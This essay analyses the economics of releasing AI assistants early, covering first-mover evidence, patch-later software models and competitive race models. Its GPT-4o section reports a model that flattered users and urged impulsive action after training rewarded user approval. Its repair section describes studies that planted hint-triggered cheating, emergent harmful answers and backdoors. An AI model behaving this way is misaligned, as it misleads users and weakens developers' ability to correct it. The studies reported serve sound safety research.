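# Do platform economics reward releasing AI assistants before they are safe?

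## What early release means and what a firm weighs

An AI assistant is a program that takes instructions in ordinary language and does tasks for its user. The best-known examples are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a survey of the moral questions these products raise, defines an assistant more strictly, as a software agent that users address in natural language and that plans and carries out a series of actions for them, in line with their expectations. An assistant that acts poses more safety risks than a program that only answers questions, because it can send emails, spend money or delete files as well as mislead its user.

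Early release means putting an assistant on the market while more testing or repair would still lower its expected harm by a meaningful amount. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. This definition is more precise than "unsafe", since every assistant has gone on sale with faults. It compares today's product with the same product a few months later, and it covers both firms that know about a fault and firms that could have found it by looking. A firm can also take a middle course, staged release, by giving access to a limited group first and widening it as evidence on safety comes in.

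### Three kinds of harm

Users notice some of the harm an assistant does. When it books the wrong flight or breaks the program it was supposed to fix, they ask for a refund or try a rival. Steven Shavell, who studies the economics of law at Harvard, describes the ideal case in *Liability for accidents* (2008). If customers know a product's risks perfectly, they pay less for a risky one, which gives the maker the right incentive to reduce the risk even without liability law. Real customers know much less, but a firm still loses money over faults its users can see.

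Users do not notice some other harms, or do not trace them to the product. For example, an assistant may give slightly wrong medical advice in confident prose, or a lonely user may come to depend on it over many months. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* lists manipulation, emotional dependence and the disclosure of private information among the risks. Harm that nobody attributes to the product hardly reduces sales. Liability can make the firm pay for such harm, but only when someone finds the cause. If victims manage to hold a firm liable for one harm in four, and courts award exactly the damage done, the firm expects to pay a quarter of the total. Under Shavell's rule, courts would have to award four times the damage to make up for the cases in which the firm is not held liable.

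The third kind of harm falls on people who never used the product, such as the victims of a criminal who uses an assistant to write malicious code or send convincing fraud to many strangers. Because these victims aren't customers, they can't penalise the firm by refusing to buy. This kind also includes rare and very large harms. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses a further difficulty with these, which is that a firm may be unable to pay everything it owes. For example, if a hypothetical firm has assets of $10 billion and a 1 in 100 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion. But the firm cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $100 million, a tenth of the harm. If the damage were twice as large, the expected harm would double but the firm's expected loss would not change.

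Economists use the term "external harm" for the part of the damage that the maker does not pay for. This part is usually small for faults that users notice, but it can be nearly all of the damage when strangers are harmed.

### Private and social rationality

A decision is privately rational if it is best for the firm's own expected profit, whatever the effect on others. It is socially rational if it is best after counting everyone's gains and losses. An example in Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) shows how the two can differ. An accident would cost its victims 100, and the party that might cause it can choose how much care to take. The last column is an addition to Shavell's figures and shows a firm that pays for half of the losses.

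| Care taken | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Total cost to everyone | Cost to a firm that pays half the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 8 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 10 |

Moderate care is best for everyone overall, because it costs 3 and prevents 5 of expected loss. A firm that pays for none of the losses takes no care, and neither does a firm that pays for half, since spending 3 would save it only 2.5. Moderate care saves the firm money only when it bears more than 60% of the losses. A firm can therefore pay for much of the harm it does and still behave as if it paid nothing. For an AI developer, another three months of testing counts as care.

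After a bad launch, it is more useful to ask whether releasing early was profitable than whether the company was reckless. People tend to ask about recklessness, which matters for blame and often for damages in court but does little to predict what firms will do. If early release was profitable, a more cautious executive would have had the same financial incentive, and so will the next firm. If it was not, the firm made a mistake, and firms already have reason to stop making mistakes that lose them money.

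### What a firm can gain from being early

Much of the possible gain comes from a few mechanisms that economists first studied in other markets.

A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The effect can be direct, as when a messaging app becomes more useful because your friends join it, or indirect, as when a game console with many owners attracts more games. In a data feedback loop, use produces data that improve the product, and the better product attracts more use. A navigation app, for example, learns about traffic jams from its own drivers' phones. A switching cost is what a user loses by moving to a rival, in money, time, habits or stored history, such as the time it takes to redirect standing payments after changing banks. Multi-homing means using several competing products at once, as passengers do when they check two ride-hailing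 apps before a trip, and it weakens the other mechanisms. Tipping is the point after which a market with network effects moves towards a single winner. For example, once enough people in a town sell their used furniture on one website, sellers stop using the others.

How much of this applies to assistants is an open question. Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025), in *Contested Ground*, argued that network effects, data feedback loops and zero prices had together allowed a few firms to dominate search and social networks, and that all three were weak or missing in generative AI at the time. They added that this could change as assistants rely more on each user's own data. (Farronato has since joined an advisory council at Anthropic, and the other three have advised technology firms, including Microsoft, on AI competition cases.)

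### The release inequality

Suppose a firm can release its assistant today or after six more months of testing and repair. Releasing today is privately rational if

**E + A + L > s × H**

| Term | Meaning | Section that examines it |
|---|---|---|
| E | Profit earned sooner | Selling software first and fixing it later |
| A | Later profit from the extra market share the firm keeps because it was ahead | When two developers each fear the other will release first; Browsers; Social networks; How much of its lead the first popular assistant kept |
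| L | Value to the firm of what it learns from use | Search engines |
| H | Additional expected harm from releasing today | Selling software first and fixing it later (quick repair shrinks it) |
| s | Share of that harm the firm pays for | Who pays when a flawed assistant causes harm |

The sections on competitors, on developers' own restraint and on standards and audits then ask what could change these terms.

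Each term is a difference between the two release dates. H, for example, is only the harm that six more months of work would have prevented. "Pays for" covers refunds, lost customers and repairs as well as lawsuits, so s can exceed one if a scandal costs a firm more in sales than the victims lost. A is usually based on the first-mover share, k, which is the fraction of the market that the earlier of two firms keeps after the second enters. If k is one half, being first brings no advantage and A is zero.

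Some invented numbers, in millions of dollars, illustrate the inequality: E is 40, A is 60, L is 10 and H is 300. The firm gains 110 by releasing today, so it releases if it expects to pay less than about 37% of the harm. Most of A is money that a rival would otherwise have earned, so the calculation for society leaves it out. Society gains 50, plus whatever users gain, beyond the price they pay, from having the assistant six months sooner. Waiting is better for society unless that gain to users exceeds 250. For a very useful product it may well do so, and early release is then better for society as a whole, even though some people are harmed.

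*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly divides the motive to race into the discounting of later profit, a contest between firms, and a hazard whose cost each firm partly leaves to others. These three parts correspond roughly to E, A and the unpaid share of H, though the paper is about how fast developers advance, not when they release a product.

The sums on the left-hand side are now very large. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported for Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and that Goldman Sachs expected the industry to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. Investors want that money back, which makes each month of delay more expensive. A highly valued developer also has more to lose in court, though a disaster large enough to put that value at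 risk would presumably lower the valuation too.

### The record of first movers

The hardest term to estimate in advance is A, the first-mover advantage, which is the extra market share or profit that a firm keeps later because it released before its rival. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the standard business-school advice was simply to be first, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* (2026). Lieberman and Montgomery's *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), the review article that made the term popular, was more cautious. It traced the advantage to three sources: a pioneer can lead in technology through patents or experience, it can take scarce assets before anyone else does, and its customers may face switching costs. It also described the advantages of later entrants: they copy the pioneer's investments cheaply, they wait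 until it is clear what works, they can enter with a newer technology, and they often face an incumbent that is slow to adapt.

Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects as a fourth source and became more doubtful about how long any of the four lasts. Their handbook chapter *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012) cites a study of 46 major innovations in which the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986.

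Yet statistics from the 1980s seemed to favour pioneers strongly. Most came from PIMS, a database built from questionnaires to businesses, in which pioneers held about 29% of their markets on average and made up 70% of market leaders. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, doubted the data because businesses that had failed were not surveyed and the survivors classified themselves. Of those survivors, 52% said they were pioneers, sometimes several in the same product category.

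Golder and Tellis used accounts written at the time, drawn from 450 articles and 125 books, to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They calculated results for the 36 categories in which they could identify the first firm to sell. Of those first firms, 47% had failed and only 11% still led their market. The average market share of the first firms was 10%.

Counting only the survivors almost doubles pioneers' average market share. The pioneers that survived had an average share of 19%, but they were only 53% of the total. The failures had a share of zero, so the average for all pioneers was 10%. This accounts for about half of the gap between 10% and the roughly 30% in earlier studies. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest mainly to later entrants being mistaken for pioneers. The firms that led each market in its early growth phase had an average share of 28%, almost exactly what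 the questionnaires had credited to pioneers, and only 8% of them had failed. But these early leaders had entered an average of 13 years after the true pioneers (five years in the categories that began after the Second World War). Pampers, for example, came 11 years after a disposable diaper called Chux. Once the first firm has gone, people easily remember the successful follower as the pioneer, and so do the follower's own staff.

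Lieberman and Montgomery dispute some of this. Golder and Tellis counted Xerox as a late entrant in copying machines, behind 3M, whereas Lieberman and Montgomery regard it as the pioneer of a separate market, plain-paper copiers. The objection has some force, since the failure rate depends on how the market is defined. But as Golder and Tellis point out, if markets are defined narrowly enough, every leader becomes the pioneer of its own niche, and then no evidence could count against the theory. Golder and Tellis's sample also favored pioneers, because it included seven categories chosen for having a famous one, and even there the pioneers averaged 21%.

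A more serious limit is that Golder and Tellis measured market share, not profit. A pioneer that disappeared after ten years may have earned its investors a good return first. Lieberman and Montgomery cite later work by Boulding and Christen, who found that pioneers earned more than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less after that. A small chance of dominating a huge market can also justify a bet that usually fails, so a low A in the inequality is not decisive if E is large.

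Pioneers' record also varies with the kind of market. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* (2002) found that pioneers did worse where buyers cared most about quality, and that they had lower shares and failed more often where later technology was much better than early technology. *First In, First Out?* (Srinivasan, Lilien and Rangaswamy, 2004) examined 45 office products and consumer durables and found that network effects shortened the pioneer's survival on average, although they could lengthen it for more radical and more technologically intense products. AI assistants seem to fit both the conditions that hurt pioneers in the first study and those that could help them in the second, so it is hard to say in advance what k should be for a chatbot.

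None of these studies measured how finished a product was when it went on sale. They recorded who came first, often by several years, while AI developers worry about weeks or months. A firm can be first with a well-tested product, and a follower can rush out a bad one because it is behind. The studies do bear on how much a firm gains by being first, which is what makes firms hurry. But a firm acts on the advantage it expects, which may be larger than the one it gets. Executives who know about Pampers but have never heard of Chux will overestimate A, and may release early even when that is the wrong choice by their own criteria.

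## Selling software first and fixing it later

Software companies were releasing unfinished products long before AI assistants existed. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson quoted what people called the Microsoft philosophy of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version ...". He thought this was perfectly rational in many markets with network effects, though cynics blamed Bill Gates's morals.

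Software also costs a great deal to write, almost nothing to copy and a lot to switch away from, so these markets tend to tip towards one firm and vendors hurry to get in. Security can even be a hindrance at that stage. A strict operating system makes life harder for the outside developers whose programs bring in the users, so the vendor leaves the protection out and the users live with the consequences. (Microsoft later had to spend heavily on security.)

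Buyers don't correct this, because they can't tell a secure product from an insecure one and so won't pay extra for security. Firms also take less care when they can pass on the cost of a failure, as Anderson showed with cash machines. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong. British banks became careless, and an epidemic of fraud followed. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security than European ones.

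The vendor Anderson describes hurries because it has rivals. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) found a motive for a vendor to hurry even without rivals.

### Why cheap repair favours large markets

The firm in their model decides how early to release a program and how much to spend on repairing it afterwards. Waiting removes faults but postpones sales, which costs the firm more when it has more customers. The cost of a correction, called a patch, hardly depends on the number of customers, because programmers write and test it once and sending it to a million people costs about the same as sending it to a thousand. So the larger the market, the more a firm gains by releasing a program with more faults and patching it later. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), an earlier version of the paper, adds that the two decisions reinforce each other, since a firm that invests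 more in patching can enter the market sooner.

Suppose a firm can release a program now with a fault, or three months later without it. Releasing now earns an extra $10 per customer, but the fault costs the firm $4 per customer in refunds and support until the patch arrives. Repairing the fault after launch also costs $1.2 million more than repairing it before, so releasing early is more profitable if the firm has more than 200,000 customers. If the product were a toaster with the same sales and refunds, and the maker had to recall it at $12 each, releasing early would lose $6 per toaster.

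| Millions of dollars | 100,000 customers | 1,000,000 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit from selling sooner | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Refunds and support before the repair | −0.4 | −4.0 |
| Repairing the program | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Net gain from releasing the program early | −0.6 | 4.8 |
| Recalling the toasters | −1.2 | −12.0 |
| Net gain from releasing the toaster early | −0.6 | −6.0 |

The software firm should wait if it has 100,000 customers and release now if it has a million. At 200,000, the two choices are equally good. The toaster maker should wait in both cases, because its repair bill grows as fast as its sales. Arora and colleagues draw the same contrast between software and physical goods, for which market size doesn't affect the choice of quality. They also find that, when costs are comparable, a software monopolist releases a product with more faults than a monopolist selling physical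 goods, but invests more in repairing it afterwards.

*Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* found that a firm with 10% higher sales of a product released its patches about 2.5 days earlier. This is some evidence for the part of the argument about repairs, but it doesn't show that firms with more customers also launch earlier, which is the more important part here.

If the argument holds, it should apply strongly to assistants. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At that scale, a $5 million repair costs one cent per user.

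### When early release is good for buyers

Arora and colleagues found that a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer faults, than is best for society, even though it can repair them cheaply. This is probably because the firm keeps only part of what its customers gain from having the product sooner, so it gives that gain too little weight.

Suppose each customer in the example gains $5 from having the program three months sooner, after subtracting the price and the trouble the fault causes. With 150,000 customers, the firm would lose $300,000 by releasing now, so it waits. But its customers would have gained $750,000 from early release, leaving the firm and its customers $450,000 better off in total.

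Competition can reduce the delay. In the 2003 version, Arora and colleagues add a second firm and find that the one whose product is worth more to customers always enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more faults at first, but customers still get more value from it because they can start using it sooner and the firm invests more in repairs.

Software released earlier and with more faults may still cause customers fewer failures over its whole life if the firm keeps testing it after launch, according to work by Jiang and others cited in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024). Customers also do some of the testing. *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013) quotes Microsoft's chief executive, who in 2002 credited automatic error reports with eliminating more than half of all errors in Office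 XP.

These results depend on buyers knowing roughly what they are getting. Someone who installs a trial version of a photo editor expects it to crash and saves their work often. People who ask an assistant about a drug dose may not know that it sometimes gets doses wrong, in which case they can't weigh that fault against the benefit of having the product sooner.

The results also depend on who is harmed. Suppose the fault in the example does $12 of harm to strangers for every customer, perhaps because it lets criminals take over customers' computers and use them to attack others. Early release then makes society worse off at every market size, since strangers lose $12 per customer while the firm and the customer together gain at most $11. With a million customers, the net loss to society is $2.2 million. But the harm to strangers doesn't reduce the firm's profit, so it still releases early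 and earns the extra $4.8 million.

### Hosted software

Arora and colleagues had in mind programs that customers install on their own computers. Nearly all assistants are hosted, meaning the model runs on the developer's machines and people reach it through a website or an app. When hosted software fails, the vendor bears more of the harm than it would if customers ran the program themselves. Hosting therefore raises s, the firm's share of the harm in the release inequality, which should make the firm more careful.

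In Choudhary and Zhang's (2015) model in *Patching the Cloud*, a vendor that hosts its software releases it earlier and with more defects than a vendor whose customers run it themselves. The hosting vendor also patches a smaller proportion of the defects and makes more profit. A plausible explanation is that hosting reduces the harm from each defect as well as shifting more of the cost to the vendor. The vendor has only one system to repair and customers don't have to install anything, so defects do damage for less time. If the harm (H) falls by more than the vendor's share of it (s) rises, the vendor has less reason to delay release.

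For assistants, the model predicts early launches, frequent changes and a long list of minor faults that go unfixed. That isn't necessarily bad for users. Choudhary and Zhang found that the number of defects left after patching may be lower than the socially efficient number. But their comparison depends on how the vendor and its users divide the cost of defects, and dividing it differently wouldn't help other people harmed by them.

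Hosting also makes every update a new release. *Silent Updates* (2026) proposes a checklist for judging how openly developers handle changes to hosted models, which includes whether a developer repeats and republishes its safety evaluation with each update. This matters because an update to a popular assistant can reach hundreds of millions of people on its first day, whereas a new program usually has few users in its first weeks, when it has the most faults. August and Niculescu assume that a firm loses goodwill over a fault in proportion to the number of people using the product.

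### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is a good test of these ideas because the company published an unusually full account of what went wrong. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

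The sycophancy came from how the model was trained. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and people tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

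The update had generally done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations of mathematics, coding and chat. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the update with those of other users, and the users with the update seemed to like it. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

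None of the tests in OpenAI's launch process measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the process. It chose to rely on good numbers over the unease of a few testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI fixed the problem very quickly, fully withdrawing the update about five days after its first release. The company started sending out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

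In one respect, this launch and repair fit the old argument for selling hosted software first and fixing it later. OpenAI released a faulty product, its users found the fault, and the company removed it from hundreds of millions of accounts without anyone having to install an update.

The launch fits the theory less well. In the models, customers dislike faults, so a firm that releases a worse product loses some money. Here users liked the fault, at least in the short run, and it registered as an improvement in the A/B test. OpenAI also seems, from outside, to have had little to gain by hurrying, because this was one of a series of updates to a product that people already used. The launch looks more like a failure of measurement than a gamble on fixing the product later. But being able to fix it easily may still have played a part, since a company that can undo a launch in a day has less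 reason to delay one because some testers feel uneasy.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) he found it concerning that the company had trained and deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from those it intended. Flattery is fairly easy to notice, and users were complaining within days, but a subtler difference in goals might have stayed in the product for months.

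OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good. It was adding tests for sycophancy to the launch process and promised to give more weight to its testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations. These measures make a repeat of the same mistake less likely. But OpenAI said that its tests would not catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot subtler problems, so it still relies partly on fixing things after release.

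### Where repair fails

Putting back the old model did nothing for people who had already acted on the new one's answers. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test that Bloomberg reported, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating the hunger pangs. ChatGPT supplied them. A user who really was ill might have eaten less that week, and no later update could change that. (GPT-4o has since figured in several lawsuits over harm to users.)

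Selling software first and fixing it later is less safe in a larger market. The vendor can spread the cost of a repair over more customers, but the fault also harms more people before the repair arrives. If a product has 500 million users, a fault that seriously harms one in a million of them harms 500 people.

People who are not customers can't penalise the vendor, and customers rarely do it for them. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own computers, but wouldn't spend even $1 to stop those computers being used to attack Amazon.

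Attackers make matters worse, because they look for faults that the vendor hasn't repaired. Anderson imagines a product with a million faults, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year can expect to find one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, which leaves a 99% chance that the attacker's fault isn't among them. (Anderson's text says 100,000 faults and a 90% chance, but his figures imply 10,000 and 99%.) He points out that a single correction sometimes removes many faults, so the defender's real odds are better, but the attacker still needs only one fault that the defender has missed.

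AI has made it easier to find such faults and to draft patches for them, which ought to favour the defender. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) argues that this hasn't led vendors to fix, before release, a larger share of the faults they know about. Nobody measures that share, as the paper concedes, so this is more an argument than a finding. It is still plausible, because writing a patch is only part of the work. Gal-Or and colleagues point out that AI can make patches quicker to draft while adding to the work of checking them. In their model, it is profitable for a firm that pays outside hackers to report faults to release earlier, but they warn that this applies in practice only if the firm can check the reports and safely deliver the repairs.

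The economics of cheap repair hardly apply to open-weight models, whose weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour, anyone can download. The developer can publish a better version but can't make anyone switch to it, and people who want the fault, for instance because it lets them get instructions for a crime, will keep the old copy. By contrast, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that the provider of a hosted service can monitor use, cut off a user or withdraw the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers to analyse the risks before training starts, since they can't revise some design decisions once the weights are public and can hardly trace the copies. It also warns that users can strip out the safeguards, and that this makes a greater difference to dangerous capabilities in larger models.

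Even a developer that keeps the weights to itself may be unable to remove a fault. Programmers can often fix an ordinary program by changing the faulty lines and checking that the fault has gone, but a language model has no such lines, so developers mostly repair its behaviour by training it further. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested how well this works. They taught two open-weight models to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior researcher had picked it. One of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, then switched to the hinted answer on 70% of the questions it got right without a hint. Retraining it on 1,000 examples of honest reasoning cut this to 6%, below the 26% they had measured before teaching it to cheat.

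He and colleagues found that repairs of this kind were often shallow and that further training could easily bring the fault back, though a developer looking at that result would probably call it fixed. Earlier research had found that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, so a model that has begun to misbehave tends to carry on. Their method builds on this by starting the model partway through a bad answer and rewarding it for recovering. This cut the cheating to 2% and lasted longer in most of their tests, but for the other model, ordinary retraining held up better against a large dose of the original bad examples.

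Faults without a clear trigger are harder to repair. He and colleagues also trained models on insecure computer code, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting expired medicines to someone who said they were bored. Because nothing specific sets off this behaviour, the researchers couldn't write examples aimed at it and had to use general safety data. *Patcher* (2026) describes a similar problem with backdoors, hidden triggers that switch off a model's safety training. Retraining on the reported case tends to fix that case but leave the trigger working in other contexts.

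He and colleagues planted these faults themselves, in models far smaller than the leading assistants, so their percentages may not apply to those assistants. OpenAI didn't have to rely on retraining in April 2025 because it could restore a recent version without the fault. If a fault has been in every version since launch, the developer has to trust the retraining or take the product off the market.

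## When two developers each fear the other will release first

A developer may release its assistant early even though it would earn more if everyone waited. Suppose two firms both believe that another six months of testing would pay for itself. But each knows that if it waits and the other doesn't, it will lose customers who may never come back, so both may release now. Economists call it preemption when a firm releases earlier than it otherwise would to get ahead of a rival. It becomes a race to the bottom when every firm does it, even though the firms would jointly earn more or society would be better off if they all waited.

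In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) worked out when this fear leads firms to release too early. They also found the opposite failure, where firms wait too long because each hopes the other will test its product on the public first. Their model is simple enough to work through by hand.

### A single firm

The model has two periods. A firm can release its product in the first period, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to release it. The product is either safe or unsafe, and nobody knows which. A safe product earns a profit of 1 in each period it is on the market. An unsafe one causes a disaster as soon as it goes on sale, and the firm pays for part or all of the damage. The firm then withdraws it, which stops the harm.

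| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Chance that a product is unsafe | 0.1 |
| L | What the firm pays if it releases an unsafe product, in multiples of one period's profit | 10 |
| β | Chance that testing exposes an unsafe product | 1 (perfect) unless stated |
| δ | Weight of the second period compared with the first | 1 |
| ρ | Correlation between the two firms' risks, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical) | 0.5 |
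| k | First-mover share | 0.8, 0.6 or 0.55 |

(L means liability here. In the release inequality it stood for the value of learning from use.)

Looking only at the first period, releasing now is worth

**Es = (1 − λ) − λL**

to the firm. In the example, Es is 0.9 − 1, or −0.1, so the firm expects to lose a little in the first period. But it also finds out whether the product is safe, and it stays on the market in the second period only if it is. That adds an expected 0.9, for a total of 0.8.

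If the firm waits, it earns nothing in the first period and releases in the second unless testing has exposed a fault. With perfect tests, it expects to earn 0.9, so waiting is better. If the tests catch only 80% of unsafe products, the firm has a 2% chance of releasing an unsafe one and paying 10, which reduces its expected profit to 0.7 and makes releasing now better. In this example, waiting is more profitable only if the tests catch more than 90% of unsafe products.

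Releasing now instead of waiting changes the firm's profit by Es + δλ(1−β)L, provided that both choices are profitable. The second term is the value of learning from release what the tests would have missed. So even a firm without rivals can have a reason to release a product it expects to lose money on at first, because public use reveals more than private testing can. Whether that is also good for society depends on how much users gain and how much of the harm the firm is liable for.

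### Two firms with perfect tests

Suppose there are two identical firms. If both release in the same period, they split the market, and each earns half the profit from a safe product or pays half the liability for an unsafe one. If only one releases in the first period, it has the whole market. In the second period, it keeps a share k if both products are safe, and its rival gets the rest.

With perfect tests, release teaches the firms nothing that they wouldn't learn by waiting. Their joint profit therefore changes only by Es, which is −0.1, whether one of them releases early or both do. If they could decide together, they would wait. But a firm deciding alone also counts the customers it would take from the other. Choi and colleagues call this the gain from preemptive entry:

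**Ep = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − ½)**

Multiplying the two terms in λ gives the chance that both products are safe, which is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 in the example. This chance is higher when the firms' products are more alike. The firms have to share the market later only if both products are safe. A firm that released first then keeps a share k of the market instead of half, so its gain is k − ½.

If the rival waits, releasing now changes a firm's profit by Es + Ep. If the rival also releases now, the firms share the first-period loss, so the change is ½Es + Ep. Releasing early is therefore more attractive when the rival does it too.

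The table uses these formulas to work out each firm's expected profit.

| k | Ep | If the rival waits: release / wait | If the rival releases: release / wait | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.257 | **0.629** / 0.473 | **0.423** / 0.216 | Both release early |
| 0.6 | 0.086 | 0.458 / **0.473** | **0.423** / 0.387 | Both release early or both wait |
| 0.55 | 0.043 | 0.415 / **0.473** | 0.423 / **0.430** | Both wait |

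When k is 0.8, a firm does better by releasing now whatever its rival does. Both release, and each earns 0.423 instead of the 0.473 it would have earned if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Neither firm can fix this by waiting alone, since it would earn only 0.216 if its rival released. A promise to wait wouldn't help unless someone could enforce it, because each firm would gain by breaking it even if it believed the other's promise.

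When k is 0.6, a firm wants to do whatever its rival does. Both wait if each expects the other to wait, but if each expects the other to release, both release and earn less than if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. A believable promise to wait would be enough to prevent it, because neither firm gains by releasing if the other waits.

But a little doubt, perhaps from a rumour about a launch date, can start this kind of race. In the example, a firm should release now if it thinks there is more than a 29% chance that its rival will.

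Let k be the share of the market that the leader keeps. When k is 0.55, the advantage of releasing first is too small to matter, and both firms wait whatever they expect the other to do. The thresholds are close together. Both firms wait if k is below about 0.56, and both release if it is above about 0.62. Executives who have forgotten the pioneers that failed may overestimate k, and two firms that expect the leader to keep 80% of the market will both release even if it would keep only 55%.

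### Whether the race is bad for everyone else

The analysis so far covers only the firms' losses from the race. Users gain from having a safe product sooner, and third parties may suffer from an unsafe one. Suppose that users gain as much from a safe product as the firms do, and that an unsafe product does 10 of damage, all of which the firms pay for. Early release then costs the firms 0.1 but gives users an extra 0.9, so society is 0.8 better off. If the damage is 30 and the firms still pay only 10, society is 1.2 worse off. Choi and colleagues, who concentrate on very large harms, show that if the damage is large enough and the two periods count equally, any race that reduces the firms' joint profit is also bad for society.

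Better tests don't necessarily end the race. With k at 0.8, both firms in the example release early however good the tests are. If the tests catch 90% of unsafe products, releasing early is also best for the two firms together, earning them 0.845 compared with 0.791 for waiting. If the tests catch 95%, the firms would earn more by waiting, 0.867, but both still release early.

The firms in this model can only release now or one period later. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed how far firms may bring their moves forward when they can choose any date and react to each other. In their model, two firms decide when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time, and the first to adopt earns more until the other follows. If one firm plans to adopt in June, the other can gain by adopting in May, which gives the first a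 reason to choose April. This continues until the date is so early, and adoption so expensive, that the leader earns no more than the follower. But if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms can also wait and adopt late, much as they can when k is 0.6 in the example.

### When each waits for the other

Besides creating a race, competition can distort the decision in another way. When one firm releases its product, its rival can watch what happens. If the two products are built in much the same way, the rival can take warning from a disaster at the first firm without suffering one itself.

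The clearest case is perfect correlation (ρ = 1), in which either both products are safe or both are unsafe. Suppose that the chance of an unsafe product is 12.5%, the tests catch 80% of unsafe products, k is 0.6, and L and δ are still 10 and 1. Each firm's expected profit is then:

| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| Wait | **0.350** | **0.213** |

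Each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so both wait and earn a combined 0.425. If both had released, they would have earned a combined 0.5. The total would have been the same if only one had released, because both firms learn everything from one trial.

Waiting is costly here because the tests aren't good enough to replace that trial. If the shared design is unsafe, there is a 36% chance that at least one of the two tests will miss the fault, and a firm whose test missed it will release. If the firms released in the first period, they would pay for an unsafe design more often but earn a period of extra profit if the design was safe. They would accept that risk if they decided jointly, but when they decide separately, each would prefer that the other take it.

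If the chance of an unsafe product is slightly lower, at 11%, one firm releases and the other waits. The firm that waits earns more (0.356 against 0.324), so each would prefer to wait, but if both wait, each earns only 0.247. Choi and colleagues point out that having only one firm release isn't wasteful when the risks are perfectly correlated, because the firms would learn nothing new from a second trial.

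Firms can also hold back when their risks are unrelated. If being first brings little advantage and there is a good chance that the rival's product will fail, a firm may wait, hoping the rival will have to leave the market. If the rival does leave, the firm can enter as a monopolist.

Firms are more likely to wait for each other when private tests are poor, the danger is fairly high and the first-mover advantage is small. A race is more likely when the advantage is large and the danger is lower. Choi and colleagues work through the case where L and δ are both 1. As the danger rises, competition first leads to a race, then to too much waiting. Above about 73% it causes no distortion, because the product is so likely to be unsafe that nobody would release it early anyway. At a danger of 60%, a race can occur if k is above 0.75, and too much waiting if it is below (apart from races driven only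 by the fear of missing out, which can happen in either range). These thresholds aren't estimates for real assistants. With L at 1, the product has to be more likely unsafe than safe before the firms have any joint reason to wait.

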